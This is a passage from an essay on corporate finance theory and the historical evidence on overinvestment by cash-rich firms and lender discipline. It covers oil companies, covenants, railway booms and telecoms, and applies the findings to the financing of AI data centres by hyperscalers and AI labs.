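The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook was more optimistic than Jensen about managers who have to raise money. In *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare* (1984), he argued that investors know managers may serve themselves, so they pay less for a company's shares and bonds unless it offers believable safeguards. Lenders receive especially detailed promises about the riskiness of the firm's operations, its payouts to shareholders and the limits of its managers' discretion. These promises also benefit shareholders.

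But a company that raised money ten years ago may since have changed its managers and its plans. In another article from 1984, which Goshen summarises, Easterbrook argued that dividends are useful because they make a firm return to the market for money. Each time it does, investors and investment banks have a new reason to examine it. This would explain why a company might pay a dividend and borrow in the same year, which otherwise seems to incur taxes and bankers' fees for no benefit.

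According to Goshen, Baumol and his colleagues found in the early 1970s that firms issuing more than trivial amounts of new shares earned about 11.2% on their retained profits, while those issuing hardly any earned about zero. This fits the argument, but a firm may sell shares because it has good projects to fund, and those projects, rather than outside scrutiny, may explain the higher return. Several economists had also criticised the methods of an earlier study by the same group.

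Under Easterbrook's argument, how often a company raises money matters. Alphabet has raised money well ahead of its needs, so it can go longer than OpenAI or Anthropic before raising more.

The argument also relies on the assumption that financing decisions affect only the people who take part in them. Easterbrook wrote that the governance rules that suit firms and investors are also best for society, because they impose no costs on people outside the contracts. If the project worth 130 to investors did 50 of damage to outsiders, it would be worth only 80 to society, but perfectly informed financiers would still fund it.

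### Too much money or too little

Shareholders would like managers to have exactly enough cash for the good projects. René Stulz's *Managerial Discretion and Optimal Financing Policies* (1990) explains why this is hard to arrange. In his model, managers enjoy investing and always claim to be short of money, and shareholders cannot observe how much the firm has. Managers therefore invest too much when cash is plentiful and too little when it really is short, because nobody believes them.

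Suppose a firm's good projects cost 100 and its cash will be either 50 or 150. A debt payment of 50 leaves exactly enough for them in the good year and nothing in the bad one. If the firm instead raises an extra 50 in advance, it can fund every good project in the bad year, but in the good year its managers have 100 to waste. The firm could do better by arranging to receive 100 in either year, since it would then need no debt payment and no extra funds. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, notes that risk management can increase the benefit of debt.

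In *Debt and Seniority*, Hart and Moore (1994) studied how existing debt affects a firm's ability to borrow more. They focused on "hard" claims, which the firm cannot postpone and which rank ahead of later debts. Short-term debt of this kind takes cash away from managers, while long-term debt stops them from pledging the same future earnings to someone else.

Their model assumes that the manager will build any project that investors will fund. Investors know what the project is worth when the time comes, but a court could not verify it, so no contract can simply forbid bad projects. The manager can raise the money if

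*earnings of the existing business + return on the new project − existing debts ≥ cost of the new project.*

A firm with no cash but an existing business worth 60 could still borrow to fund the same project, which costs 100 and is worth 80. New lenders would have a claim on 140, so they would lend the 100 even though they know the project loses money. The old business's profits would cover the project's losses, at the shareholders' expense. If earlier lenders already had first claim on 60, only 80 would be left for the new lenders, and they would refuse.

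A larger debt can block good projects too. Suppose the old business is worth 60, the earlier lenders are owed 100, and a new project costs 100 and is worth 130. The new lenders could claim only 90, so they refuse to fund a project that would have gained 30. If shareholders knew the old business would be worth 60, they could set the debt at exactly 60 and get the right decision every time, but they usually have to set the debt before they know that value.

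A company that has to borrow may therefore not need to convince lenders that its project is sound. Alphabet's bondholders can be repaid from its advertising revenue, so they do not need to believe that a particular data centre will be profitable. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also have modest debts relative to their earnings, which leaves them plenty of unpledged income to offer lenders. Oracle has heavier debts, so its lenders are closer to having to consider what the new project will earn.

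Hart and Moore exclude project finance, in which lenders have a claim on one project but not on the rest of the business, and so have to judge the project itself. The bonds that Applied Digital's subsidiary sold for its North Dakota data centre are fairly close to project finance, although the parent company promised to cover the cost of finishing the data centre. Meta's Hyperion campus also has a separate owner, but Meta's guarantee lets the lenders rely partly on Meta's other income.

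### Jensen's exception and the AI companies

Jensen did not think heavy debt was necessary for fast-growing firms with large, highly profitable projects and no spare cash. These firms must regularly raise money in the financial markets, and each time, investors can evaluate the company, its managers and its plans. Investment banks and analysts help with the evaluation, and the price investors will pay reflects what they concluded. Raising new money already subjects managers to monitoring, so a large debt adds less.

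Hart and Moore reach a compatible result by a different argument. In their model, a growing company that cannot pay for its next project from current earnings, and is always worth more operating than liquidated, is best off with no short-term debt, because such debt could only force it to close needlessly.

Stulz points out that the cost of managers' freedom depends on a firm's growth opportunities as well as its cash, and that the oil companies in Jensen's best-known example would probably have behaved differently with good projects in their own industry. Jensen repeated the point in 1989. He predicted trouble for many public corporations but thought the form still suited growth companies with more profitable opportunities than cash to fund them.

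OpenAI and Anthropic already resembled the exception before 2025, because they were growing quickly, had no older business to draw on and kept returning to investors for money. But some of those investors were also their suppliers, and a supplier may judge a plan to buy more from it more leniently.

The hyperscalers had the cash and independence that worried Jensen, but they were not the slow-growing companies where he thought the danger was greatest. They also returned some of their cash to shareholders. Meta, for example, was still paying dividends and buying back shares in 2025. Premise 2 described the hyperscalers well, because they could build without asking new investors for money, but the theory alone cannot establish that they built badly.

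Since then, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have come to look more like the exception, at least in their accounts. All three are growing fast and selling bonds, and in the third quarter of 2026 each spent more than its operations brought in. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) uses the pecking order to explain why the hyperscalers were largely insulated from rising bond yields while they relied on internal funds. Now that they rely partly on outside money, higher yields should reduce the amount they want to raise. A company that spends its own cash also gives up the interest it could have earned. A careful manager would count that as a cost, but no lender requires it.

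Alphabet's decision to sell shares is harder to interpret. Pecking order theory ranks equity as the last choice for funding, and Myers and Majluf reason that investors will suspect a firm's shares are overpriced if it sells them when it has other ways to pay. But Jung, Kim and Stulz, in *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*, found that firms with good investment opportunities were more likely to issue equity than debt, and that their share prices reacted less to the announcement. Some firms without good opportunities also issued equity, so the sale does not show whether Alphabet has them.

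Microsoft still has the freedom that Jensen described, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now have to raise part of their money from outside. These three meet the exception in full only if their AI projects are highly profitable, and much of the revenue that would show this is years away. Lenders who can count on income from advertising, shopping and existing cloud services do not have to decide whether the AI projects will be that profitable before they lend.

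## Do cash-rich firms overinvest, and do creditors stop them?

Economists have tested Jensen's theory by finding firms that seemed to have more cash than good projects and tracing where the money went. Others have studied what lenders do once they gain power over a borrower. Nearly all of these economists judge an investment by its value to shareholders, so their findings are much more relevant to premise 3 than to premise 4.

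### Oil companies after 1973

Jensen took his main evidence from the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies expanded because they expected further rises. Then oil consumption fell, price forecasts came down, and interest rates and drilling costs rose, leaving the industry with more reserves and refineries than it needed. It was also extremely profitable, because its existing oil had become so valuable. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, more than a quarter of the total for 200 top firms in a business magazine's survey.

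The companies kept drilling. Jensen cites an analyst's study of 30 large oil firms, which found that on average they earned less than 10% on their pretax exploration and development spending between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of the value of the industry's discoveries ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Vydec, which made office equipment. Jensen ranks such purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he blames some of the losses on bad luck.

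Share prices offer a second test. If managers expand for the sake of size, a company's shares should fall when it raises its capital budget. McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, collected 658 announcements from 1975 to 1981 in which American companies raised or lowered their capital budgets. They compared each company's share return over the two days around the announcement with its usual two-day return, which averaged about 0.2%.

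| Announcement | Number | Average two-day return |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial firms, all budget increases | 427 | +1.21% |
| Increases mainly for exploration and development | 84 | −0.55% |
| Increases for exploration combined with general plant | 55 | +2.27% |
| Industrial firms, all budget decreases | 120 | −1.52% |
| Public utilities, all budget increases | 83 | −0.09% |

Investors generally welcomed higher spending by industrial companies, except on exploration, which was mostly by companies looking for oil and gas. Utilities' share prices barely moved when they raised spending, as one would expect if regulators let them earn only a normal return on new investment.

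The exploration result is weaker evidence of waste than it first appears. Jensen, citing later work by the same two economists, wrote that oil companies' shares also rose when they cut exploration, but in the 1985 paper that rise rests on nine announcements and could be chance. Budgets that combined exploration with ordinary plant produced the largest gains of any category. McConnell and Muscarella also report explanations other than waste. A company might explore more because its reserves had turned out to be smaller than it thought, or spend more because drilling had become expensive. Either would be bad news for shareholders even if the spending were sensible.

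The study also can't separate companies that spent their own cash from companies that borrowed. More than 90% of the industrial announcements gave no source of funds, and McConnell and Muscarella thought the remaining sample was too small to analyse. Investors distrusted one kind of spending, but we can't tell from these figures whether their distrust was related to self-funding.

There is more direct evidence that oil executives sometimes choose projects for their own benefit. *CEO Pet Projects* found that more than 22% of the chief executives in its sample privately owned land near oil and gas fields. A firm was nearly three times as likely to start exploring a field where its chief executive owned investment land as a similar field in the same region. Drilling makes such land more valuable, so the executive gains even if the company's shareholders do not.

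Takeovers and debt eventually forced the oil companies to cut back. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. Each spent more than $4 billion buying back 25% to 53% of its shares, made major cuts in capital spending and raised its dividend. Their shareholders gained 20% to 35% of the companies' market value. By contrast, Diamond-Shamrock announced a restructuring that reduced its cash dividends by 43% and added $100 million a year to exploration, and its market value fell by 2% that day. In these cases the pressure came from shareholders and would-be acquirers, not from lenders refusing to pay for wells, and borrowing was a way to take cash out of managers' control.

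Managers may also respond to shareholders even when they face no takeover threat. *Investment Opportunities, Market Feedback, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2026) found that during the shale boom, oil and gas firms' investment became more sensitive to how share prices reacted to their spending forecasts. The paper attributes this to managers learning from well-informed traders. A company can learn this way even if it never needs those traders' money.

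### Lawsuit windfalls

Firms with high cash flow usually also have good business prospects, so it is hard to tell whether they invest because they have cash or because they have ideas. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) avoided this problem in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* by studying companies that won money in court. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits and kept 11 winners whose awards were large but did not improve the prospects of their current business. Several, for example, had sued over products they no longer made.

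The 11 firms had poor prospects. Their median Tobin's Q, the ratio of the market value of a firm's assets to their book value, was 0.52. A low Q suggests that investors expect a dollar spent inside the firm to produce less than a dollar of value. The median award, after tax and legal fees, equalled 22% of the firm's assets. If managers had been acting for shareholders, they should have paid most of the award out to them.

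The firms mostly bought other companies. Over roughly the next three years, the median firm spent about as much on acquisitions as it had won, while its investment in its existing business rose by only 6% of the award. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. The median firm did not raise its dividend, and its top three executives received extra cash pay worth 16% of the award. Some firms bought back shares, but generally from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers.

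Creditors did not restrain any of this. Long-term debt rose at most of the firms, with a median increase of 15% of the award, and most renegotiated their loans and opened new credit lines on better terms. The award had made the firms safer borrowers, so banks were willing to lend them more regardless of what they planned to buy, as Hart and Moore's model predicts.

Blanchard and colleagues estimated that the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than if it had put its investment money in a bank account of similar risk. This estimate depends heavily on how much investment a firm is assumed to need to maintain its value. Under a different assumption, the median loss was about $55,000. The sample is also tiny, and the researchers chose these firms because they had little worth investing in. Unexpectedly, the three firms that made no significant acquisitions all merged with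 other companies within three years, so a manager who wants to stay in charge may be safer spending the cash badly than keeping it.

### The oil companies' other businesses

Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to test how losing cash affects investment. Many oil companies owned subsidiaries in other industries, whose prospects should have depended little on the price of oil. Lamont found that the companies still cut investment in these subsidiaries significantly, compared with the median for each subsidiary's industry. They made most of the cuts in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. The obvious reading is that companies had been using oil profits to support weak businesses and withdrew that support when the profits fell.

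In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, Federal Reserve economist Schnure (1997) tested whether Lamont's 26 companies had really been short of cash. Schnure reasoned that if a company had enough cash in 1985 and too little in 1986, its cash flow must have fallen by more than its investment. Only 12 of the 26 met this condition. Cash flow rose at six. The chemicals company DuPont, for instance, took in over $750 million more than the year before and still cut its capital spending by $309 million.

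The companies had other resources. Their combined cash and securities rose by more than a quarter in 1986, to $31.5 billion. Fourteen bought back shares, and twelve sold bonds to the public. Schnure concluded that only two firms had been seriously short of money, and both had probably been short in 1985 as well.

Lack of cash therefore seems unlikely to have forced most of the cuts. Schnure thinks many of the companies were reacting to worse investment opportunities. Alternatively, executives who had been generous to weak subsidiaries when oil was expensive may have become stricter when it was cheap, even though they could have afforded to carry on. That would still be evidence of earlier waste, but outside financiers would not have ended it.

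### Acquisitions by cash-rich companies

Harford (1999) tested the theory on a larger scale in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, using 487 takeover bids made between 1977 and 1993. He found that companies with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to attempt acquisitions and to buy outside their own industry. When these companies made bids, their shareholders lost seven cents for every dollar of excess cash the company held. The merged businesses also performed unusually badly afterwards.

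Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, found that the losses continued after the announcement. The more cash an acquirer had held, the lower its later share returns and return on operating assets. Investors had apparently anticipated only part of this poor performance when the deal was announced.

Later work disputes whether holding cash leads firms to make bad acquisitions. Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, found that investors reacted worse to cash-rich acquirers only when the acquirer paid at least partly in its own shares. This fits Myers and Majluf's reasoning about share sales, in which the bidder's share price falls because investors suspect it was too high. The acquisition itself may be good. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* rejects Harford's conclusion in its title. But investors' suspicion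 about overpriced shares does not easily explain why Harford and Oler both found weaker operating results after the deals.

### Measuring surplus cash across whole markets

The studies so far look at special events. Richardson (2006), in *Over-investment of free cash flow*, tried to measure overinvestment for ordinary firms in ordinary years, using 58,053 annual observations of American companies from 1988 to 2002. The method begins by predicting how much a firm should invest in new projects from its growth prospects, size, age, debt, cash, past share returns and previous investment. Then

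*overinvestment = actual new investment − predicted new investment.*

Richardson counts research spending as investment, along with buildings, equipment and acquisitions. Free cash flow is the cash left after a firm maintains its assets and pays for the predicted investment, which is closer to Jensen's definition than the figure companies publish. Richardson found overinvestment concentrated in the firms with the most free cash flow. On average, firms with positive free cash flow overinvested about 20% of it and kept about 41% as cash and securities. Overinvestment appeared lower at firms with activist shareholders.

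In this test, "overinvestment" means investment that the formula did not predict, so a company that discovers an excellent opportunity before its share price reflects it will seem to be overinvesting. A sudden, justified expansion can also look like waste, because the prediction relies partly on the previous year's investment. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, agreed that the firms' investment followed their cash flow too closely for financing to be irrelevant, but thought that conceptual and practical problems undermined Richardson's attempt to identify why.

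### Why investment follows cash

Kaplan and Zingales had already shown that a link between cash flow and investment proves little. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen reported in 1988 that investment moved especially closely with cash flow at firms that paid low dividends, and inferred that these firms had trouble raising outside money. In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Kaplan and Zingales read the annual reports of 49 of these firms year by year. They judged that the firm could have invested more in 85% of cases. The link between cash flow and investment was closest at the firms with the easiest access to money.

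A close link between cash flow and investment does not show whether a firm is short of money or wasting it. *Profitable Investments or Dissipated Cash?* found that oil and gas firms spent more on exploration leases after unusually good cash flow. The firms might have been wasting the money, buying good leases they could not afford before, or treating high profits as a sign that drilling would be profitable.

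Managers may also be too optimistic. In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) used a quarterly survey of American chief financial officers and found that their forecasts of earnings growth explained companies' investment well. The forecasts were also predictably wrong, because the officers extrapolated too much from recent earnings. A company whose managers forecast this way will overinvest after good years even if they care only about shareholders. Making it borrow would help only if its lenders were less optimistic, and they may not be, since they will have seen the same good years.

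Many firms with large cash reserves do not seem to waste them. Opler, Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson studied American listed companies from 1971 to 1994 in *The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings* (1999). They found that firms with strong growth prospects and risky income held more cash, which is consistent with protecting good projects against a bad year. Successful firms accumulated more than shareholders' interests seemed to require, but the excess had little short-run effect on capital spending or acquisitions. When a firm's excess cash shrank sharply, it was usually because the firm had lost money on its operations.

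Mikkelson and Partch reached a similar conclusion in *Do Persistent Large Cash Reserves Hinder Performance?* (2003). They followed 89 companies that had kept more than a quarter of their assets in cash for five years. These companies then performed as well as similar firms or better, and spent more on research.

Mikkelson and Partch disagree with Harford partly because the studies selected different firms. Their sample would have excluded a company that spent its cash reserves on a bad acquisition in the second year. Harford measured returns only for companies that made a bid, which leaves out those that held their cash. Large cash reserves probably do little harm in most years but make a bad acquisition more likely in a few.

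According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Disgorge the Cash* (2015), the once strong relationship between American companies' cash flow and their investment had disappeared over the previous thirty years, as firms sent more money to shareholders, which is roughly what Jensen wanted. A result from the oil companies of 1980 therefore may not describe a typical cash-rich company today, although the hyperscalers have lately gone back to spending their cash on construction.

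### Who pays for research

Firms that do research and development (R&D) have a good reason to keep their own cash. *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2010) explains that at least half of R&D spending typically pays scientists and engineers. What they learn is valuable to the company, but a bank cannot seize and sell it, and the company loses some of it when an employee leaves. The results are also very uncertain, which suits shareholders better than lenders. Established firms therefore tend to fund research from profits, and young firms by selling shares.

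*Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) measured how cash flow and money raised from new shares affected R&D at 1,347 American high-technology companies between 1990 and 2004. R&D rose and fell with both at young companies, but neither had a significant effect at mature ones. The effects at young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s and the decline that followed.

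Shareholders don't generally treat research as waste. Jensen cites a study of 324 firms in which economists at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that share prices rose when companies announced more R&D. In McConnell and Muscarella's sample, share prices didn't move unusually after the eight announcements of bigger budgets for research alone.

Frontier AI requires spending on both research and physical assets such as data centres and chips. Debt is much better suited to funding the physical assets, because a lender can seize them but can't seize a researcher's knowledge of how to train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the young companies in Brown and colleagues' study, which depended on selling shares to fund their research, while the hyperscalers resemble the mature ones, which could keep their research steady when finance became scarce.

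### How a broken covenant gives lenders power

A borrower can break a loan contract without missing a payment. Suppose a company owes a bank 400 and has promised to keep its debt below four times its annual earnings. When it earns 110, the ratio is about 3.6. If earnings fall to 95, the ratio rises to 4.2 and the company is in default. The bank may then demand the whole 400 at once, which the company doesn't have.

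Banks rarely call in the loan after a breach. They usually overlook the breach in return for concessions such as a higher interest rate, a smaller credit line or a limit on capital spending. The threat to call in the loan gives them a say in decisions managers normally make.

In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Chava and Roberts tested whether lenders use the power they gain when a firm breaks a loan covenant to restrain its investment. Firms that break covenants are often in trouble and might have cut investment anyway, so they compared firms just on either side of the covenant limit, which should differ very little except in whether the bank had gained this power. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the firm's capital, a drop of roughly 13% from the earlier level of investment. The fall was largest where lenders had the most reason to worry about managers'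 motives or about managers knowing things the lenders didn't.

Some lenders restrict investment from the start. For *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2009), Nini, Smith and Sufi read 3,720 loan agreements between banks and American listed companies and found that 32% directly limited the borrower's capital spending. After companies accepted a new limit, they invested less, their operating performance improved and their market value rose. This is some of the best support for premise 3. If lenders had mostly blocked good projects, market value should have fallen, so the rise suggests that they stopped projects that were bad for shareholders too.

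Zapata, one of the two oil companies that Schnure judged genuinely short of money in 1986, shows how selective lenders can be. It had defaulted on some of its debt and was operating under an agreement with its banks. Its non-oil business made one of the deepest investment cuts among the 26 companies, and Schnure thinks the lenders' influence likely contributed. Yet Zapata got a new loan to complete a gas field, and the bank took a claim on the field.

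Gu, Mao and Tian found in *Banks' Interventions and Firms' Innovation* (2017) that companies produced fewer patents after a covenant breach, but the quality of the patents did not fall. Companies cut back mainly on inventions unrelated to their core business and appeared to redeploy their inventors. Their market value rose. After a breach, banks seem to make research narrower as well as smaller. That helped shareholders, but a patent count does not measure what the public lost if some of the abandoned work would have been useful to others.

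### Why highly rated borrowers escape

These results all depend on the borrower having covenants it might plausibly break. Nini and colleagues found that limits on capital spending became more common as a borrower's credit worsened. Bank loans to weaker companies often include financial tests that the borrower must pass every quarter, but bonds from highly rated companies usually have none. These bonds typically limit the use of assets as security for other debts and require any company that takes over the issuer to take on its bonds. They do not normally limit how much the issuer may invest or how much more it may borrow without security.

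Meta's annual reports, for example, state that its notes are not subject to any financial covenants. If Meta's earnings halved, its bondholders would gain no say over its capital budget as long as it kept paying them. Bond investors accept this because they expect Meta to repay them from its advertising income, and because a company with many other sources of money would not agree to covenants. Lenders therefore have the fewest contractual rights to stop wasteful spending by the borrowers with the most cash to waste.

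Investors can still charge more or refuse to buy the next bond, but they may be slow to notice a problem. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied Chinese listed companies that talked about AI in their reports much more than their AI patents justified. At first, these companies borrowed more cheaply than others. After a national plan in 2021 made AI a priority and drew lenders' attention to it, the companies' borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other companies', which removed most of the advantage. Patents are an imperfect measure of AI work, since a company can use AI heavily without patenting anything. But lenders seem to have rewarded AI claims for years before they began to check them.

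On a $1 billion loan, the lower figure would add $1.25 million a year. Even a much bigger penalty would hardly affect Alphabet, because interest on all the bonds it issued in 2026 takes only a small part of its operating cash flow.

### What applies to AI companies

The evidence of waste comes mostly from firms with few good investment opportunities. Investors value the hyperscalers at several times the book value of their assets, whereas the median lawsuit winner was worth about half of book value. The hyperscalers also spend mainly on their own data centres and research, while Harford's results concern acquisitions, especially in unfamiliar industries. Neither study is a good basis for predicting that a particular AI data centre will lose money.

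The oil companies are a closer parallel than their low returns suggest. In the mid-1970s they too had rising prices and forecasts that seemed to justify expansion. Their old wells stayed very profitable after new ones had stopped being worthwhile, so high overall profits hid the poor returns on new drilling. Alphabet's advertising profits could hide poor returns on AI in the same way. A high market value is also weak evidence that the next data centre is a good investment, because it reflects the whole company. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that using a firm's average Q to judge its next project is standard but not necessarily safe.

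Research on covenants applies best to companies with weak credit that build data centres for others, such as Applied Digital and CoreWeave. If their earnings disappoint, their lenders may well gain the power to make them build less. The hyperscalers' bondholders have no comparable power. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares, so a shortage of willing investors would threaten their research more than a broken covenant would.

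If lenders gained control of an AI developer, Gu and colleagues' findings suggest that the developer would first drop the research least related to its main business. The effect on the safety of its models would depend on what that research was. A lender that wants its money back has as much reason to end safety research that no customer pays for as to end a speculative attempt to build a more dangerous model.

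## Lenders in the railway, telecoms and shale booms

A covenant restrains one troubled borrower at a time, but in a boom many firms build at once, and their financiers often share their optimism. Railways in the nineteenth century, telecoms networks in the late 1990s and American shale oil in the 2010s all relied heavily on outside money, so they can help test whether having to raise money makes firms invest less, or more carefully. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that American AI investment in mid-2025 was about as large relative to the economy as the shale boom, and half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. AI investment has grown quickly since then.

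### Shareholders in Britain's Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Over the next four years, Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of new line. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) traces practically all the money to private sources, overwhelmingly individuals. Many of them knew business well. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) uses lists of subscribers to new lines to show that merchants had promised 31% of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, had promised 1.2%.

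A subscriber paid 10% of a share's price at the start and had to pay the rest when the company called for it during construction. Investors therefore made their decision years before the company spent most of their money. Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and fell by 64% over the next four years. Yet construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

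Falling share prices discouraged new projects. Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new railway in 1846, 371 in 1848 and 8 in 1850. But companies kept building lines they had already started, because a small return on a finished railway seemed better than nothing from an abandoned one.

Some shareholders wanted to escape their commitments. In December 1847 the House of Commons debated a bill to postpone railway works for two years. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, a member named Wyld hoped that Parliament would go further and release shareholders from their contracts. By 1852 companies had built about 60% of the mileage that Parliament had approved. *Railway Mania*, a website about the episode, links many of the abandoned schemes to investors' difficulty in making their payments, a problem that could stop good lines as easily as bad ones.

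Investors could have seen the losses coming. The official forecasts for the new lines showed profits of only about 7% of capital, compared with 10% to 15% for the lines of the 1830s, and engineers had often exceeded their cost estimates. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey of the industry. Odlyzko argues that readers could have worked out from its figures that the industry as a whole would earn little.

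The forecasts left almost no room for error. A line expected to cost £100 and make a profit of £7 a year, after spending 40% of its revenue on running the trains, would need revenue of about £11.70. Construction actually cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of that revenue. With revenue 35% below forecast, the line would take in about £7.60 and keep £3.80, a return of 2.5% on the £150 it had cost. Average dividends fell from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850, according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015).

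Established railways also issued bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and the holders of both almost always did very well. As in Hart and Moore's model, profits from the old lines covered what the company owed them, so they had little reason to object to new lines that ruined the ordinary shareholders.

Historians disagree about why successful railways expanded so much. Campbell and Turner think managers were right to fear their rivals. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had a monopoly on the 80-mile route from London to Southampton. By 1850 passengers could make most of the journey on the Great Western by travelling only eight extra miles. The companies most exposed to competition expanded most, and in 1850 those with larger networks earned higher returns. Each company may therefore have been better off building,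 even though all of them would have gained if none had built. *The AI investment race* (2026) finds the same problem in a model of today's AI spending.

McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways began the expansion themselves in 1843 and 1844, and that it was a long-run disaster for their shareholders. Campbell and Turner's comparison of returns can't settle the disagreement, because it covers 17 companies after the building was finished and doesn't show what would have happened if the leading railways had held back at the start.

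McCartney also explains why shareholders supported the expansion. Managers had to ask them for money to build new lines, and did so through rights issues, which offer existing shareholders new shares, usually for less than the market price. While share prices stayed high, shareholders could profit from each new line before it was built, which made them keener to build.

Shareholders did eventually challenge their directors. Coates (2021), in *Apathetic and outmanoeuvred by insiders*, studied nine railway companies in Britain and New England whose shareholders set up committees to investigate management, usually after results had worsened. The committees exposed conflicts of interest and helped to remove senior directors, but left strategy to the managers.

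### Jay Cooke and the Northern Pacific

American railways borrowed much more. In the early 1870s investors put about $500 million a year into their bonds. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, drawing on a recent history of the period, equates that to $600 billion in today's economy. The Northern Pacific was among the most ambitious borrowers. Congress had created the company in 1864 to build a line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast, and promised it 40 million acres along the route.

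The banker Jay Cooke, famous for selling government bonds during the Civil War, declined to finance the railway in 1866. He changed his mind when the company offered him a 12% commission on every bond he sold, plus $200 of its stock for each $1,000 of bonds. Other financial institutions still did not want the bonds.

Their refusal was the kind of discipline that premise 3 predicts, but it didn't stop the railway, because Cooke sold the bonds to the public instead. At the peak he employed 1,500 salespeople and paid 1,300 newspapers, both directly and for advertising. Many of the buyers were small investors, some of them well informed, according to the historian Richard White, quoted on the history site Bunk. They had trusted Cooke, whose commission depended on how many bonds he sold, not on whether the railway could repay them.

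Between bond sales, Cooke lent the railway money that customers had deposited in his bank. This gave him a reason to keep lending, because a halt to construction would have endangered the loans he had already made. In 1873, stock market crashes in Vienna led European investors to sell American railway bonds, and no new buyers came forward, as Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age* recounts. Cooke's bank failed on 18 September. Creditors then lost confidence in other railways and in the banks that had financed them, and a depression followed.

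The European investors cut off sound and unsound borrowers alike, because of trouble at home as well as the railways' poor returns. By then, the Northern Pacific had spent most of the money it had raised. The company went bankrupt and did not complete its line to the Pacific until 1883.

### What J. P. Morgan's control changed

Many American railways went bankrupt again in the 1890s, including the Northern Pacific. The investment bank J. P. Morgan reorganised several of them. Typically, bondholders accepted lower fixed payments, and shareholders put in more money or gave up part of their claim. Morgan often added a voting trust, in which shareholders kept their right to dividends but gave their votes to a few trustees for several years. The trustees could then choose the directors, and through them control the managers and the budget. Morgan is said to have told railway executives who overstepped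 that their railroad belonged to his clients. Cooke's bondholders, who were scattered across the country, had never had such power.

Some railways did not welcome Morgan. W. P. Clyde, an executive of the Richmond Terminal railway, reportedly told him that he had twice bought its shares at 7 or 8 and sold them at 15, and saw no reason to stop. Insiders who profited from swings in the share price had much to lose from a banker's supervision.

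*Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?* (De Long, 1991) tested whether supervision helped shareholders by comparing 20 companies that had a Morgan partner on the board in 1912, nine of them railways, with 62 others of similar size. Relative to the book value of their equity, the Morgan companies' shares were worth about 30% more. De Long estimated a nine in ten chance that the true effect was positive and a two in three chance that it was between 10% and 40%.

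Investors seem to have been paying for higher earnings rather than for the Morgan name alone. When De Long compared equally profitable companies, the average premium almost vanished. But Morgan's partners may have joined the boards of companies that were already doing well. They may also have raised profits by reducing competition. The Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, held a large block of shares in the Erie, so it would have hurt itself by undercutting the Erie's prices.

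The railways' own results were mixed. Shareholders in the Atchison and the Reading earned more than 14% a year from the mid-1890s, when Morgan's men joined the boards, until 1913. Those in the Erie, the Southern and the New Haven earned between 3.7% and 5.2%, while the stock market returned about 8%.

The New Haven railway overexpanded with a Morgan partner on its board. The lawyer Louis Brandeis warned leading Boston bankers that it was taking on more debt than it could bear, and asked them to alert Morgan. They answered that they did not dare, because the New Haven was his particular pet. The railway collapsed in 1913.

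Morgan's allies also used their power to make AT&T, the telephone company, invest more. AT&T came close to default as it struggled to raise money before the panic of 1907. The bankers continued to fund it on condition that Theodore Vail became president. Vail had left the company twenty years earlier because its owners preferred high dividends to building a national network. He now built that network, which De Long judges to have been good for shareholders and for the American economy.

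### Lenders, suppliers and analysts in telecoms

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors, and investors expected the internet to need enormous capacity. The Financial Times reported in September 2001 that telecoms companies had borrowed $890 billion from banks and $415 billion from bond investors since 1996, and had raised $500 billion by selling shares. Odlyzko estimates that America's new long-distance fibre networks cost around $100 billion.

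In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using 2.7% of the fibre they had installed. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than adding fibre to it, so a sensible company lays more than it needs. But several companies had dug trenches along the same routes, and the price of capacity collapsed when they all tried to sell it.

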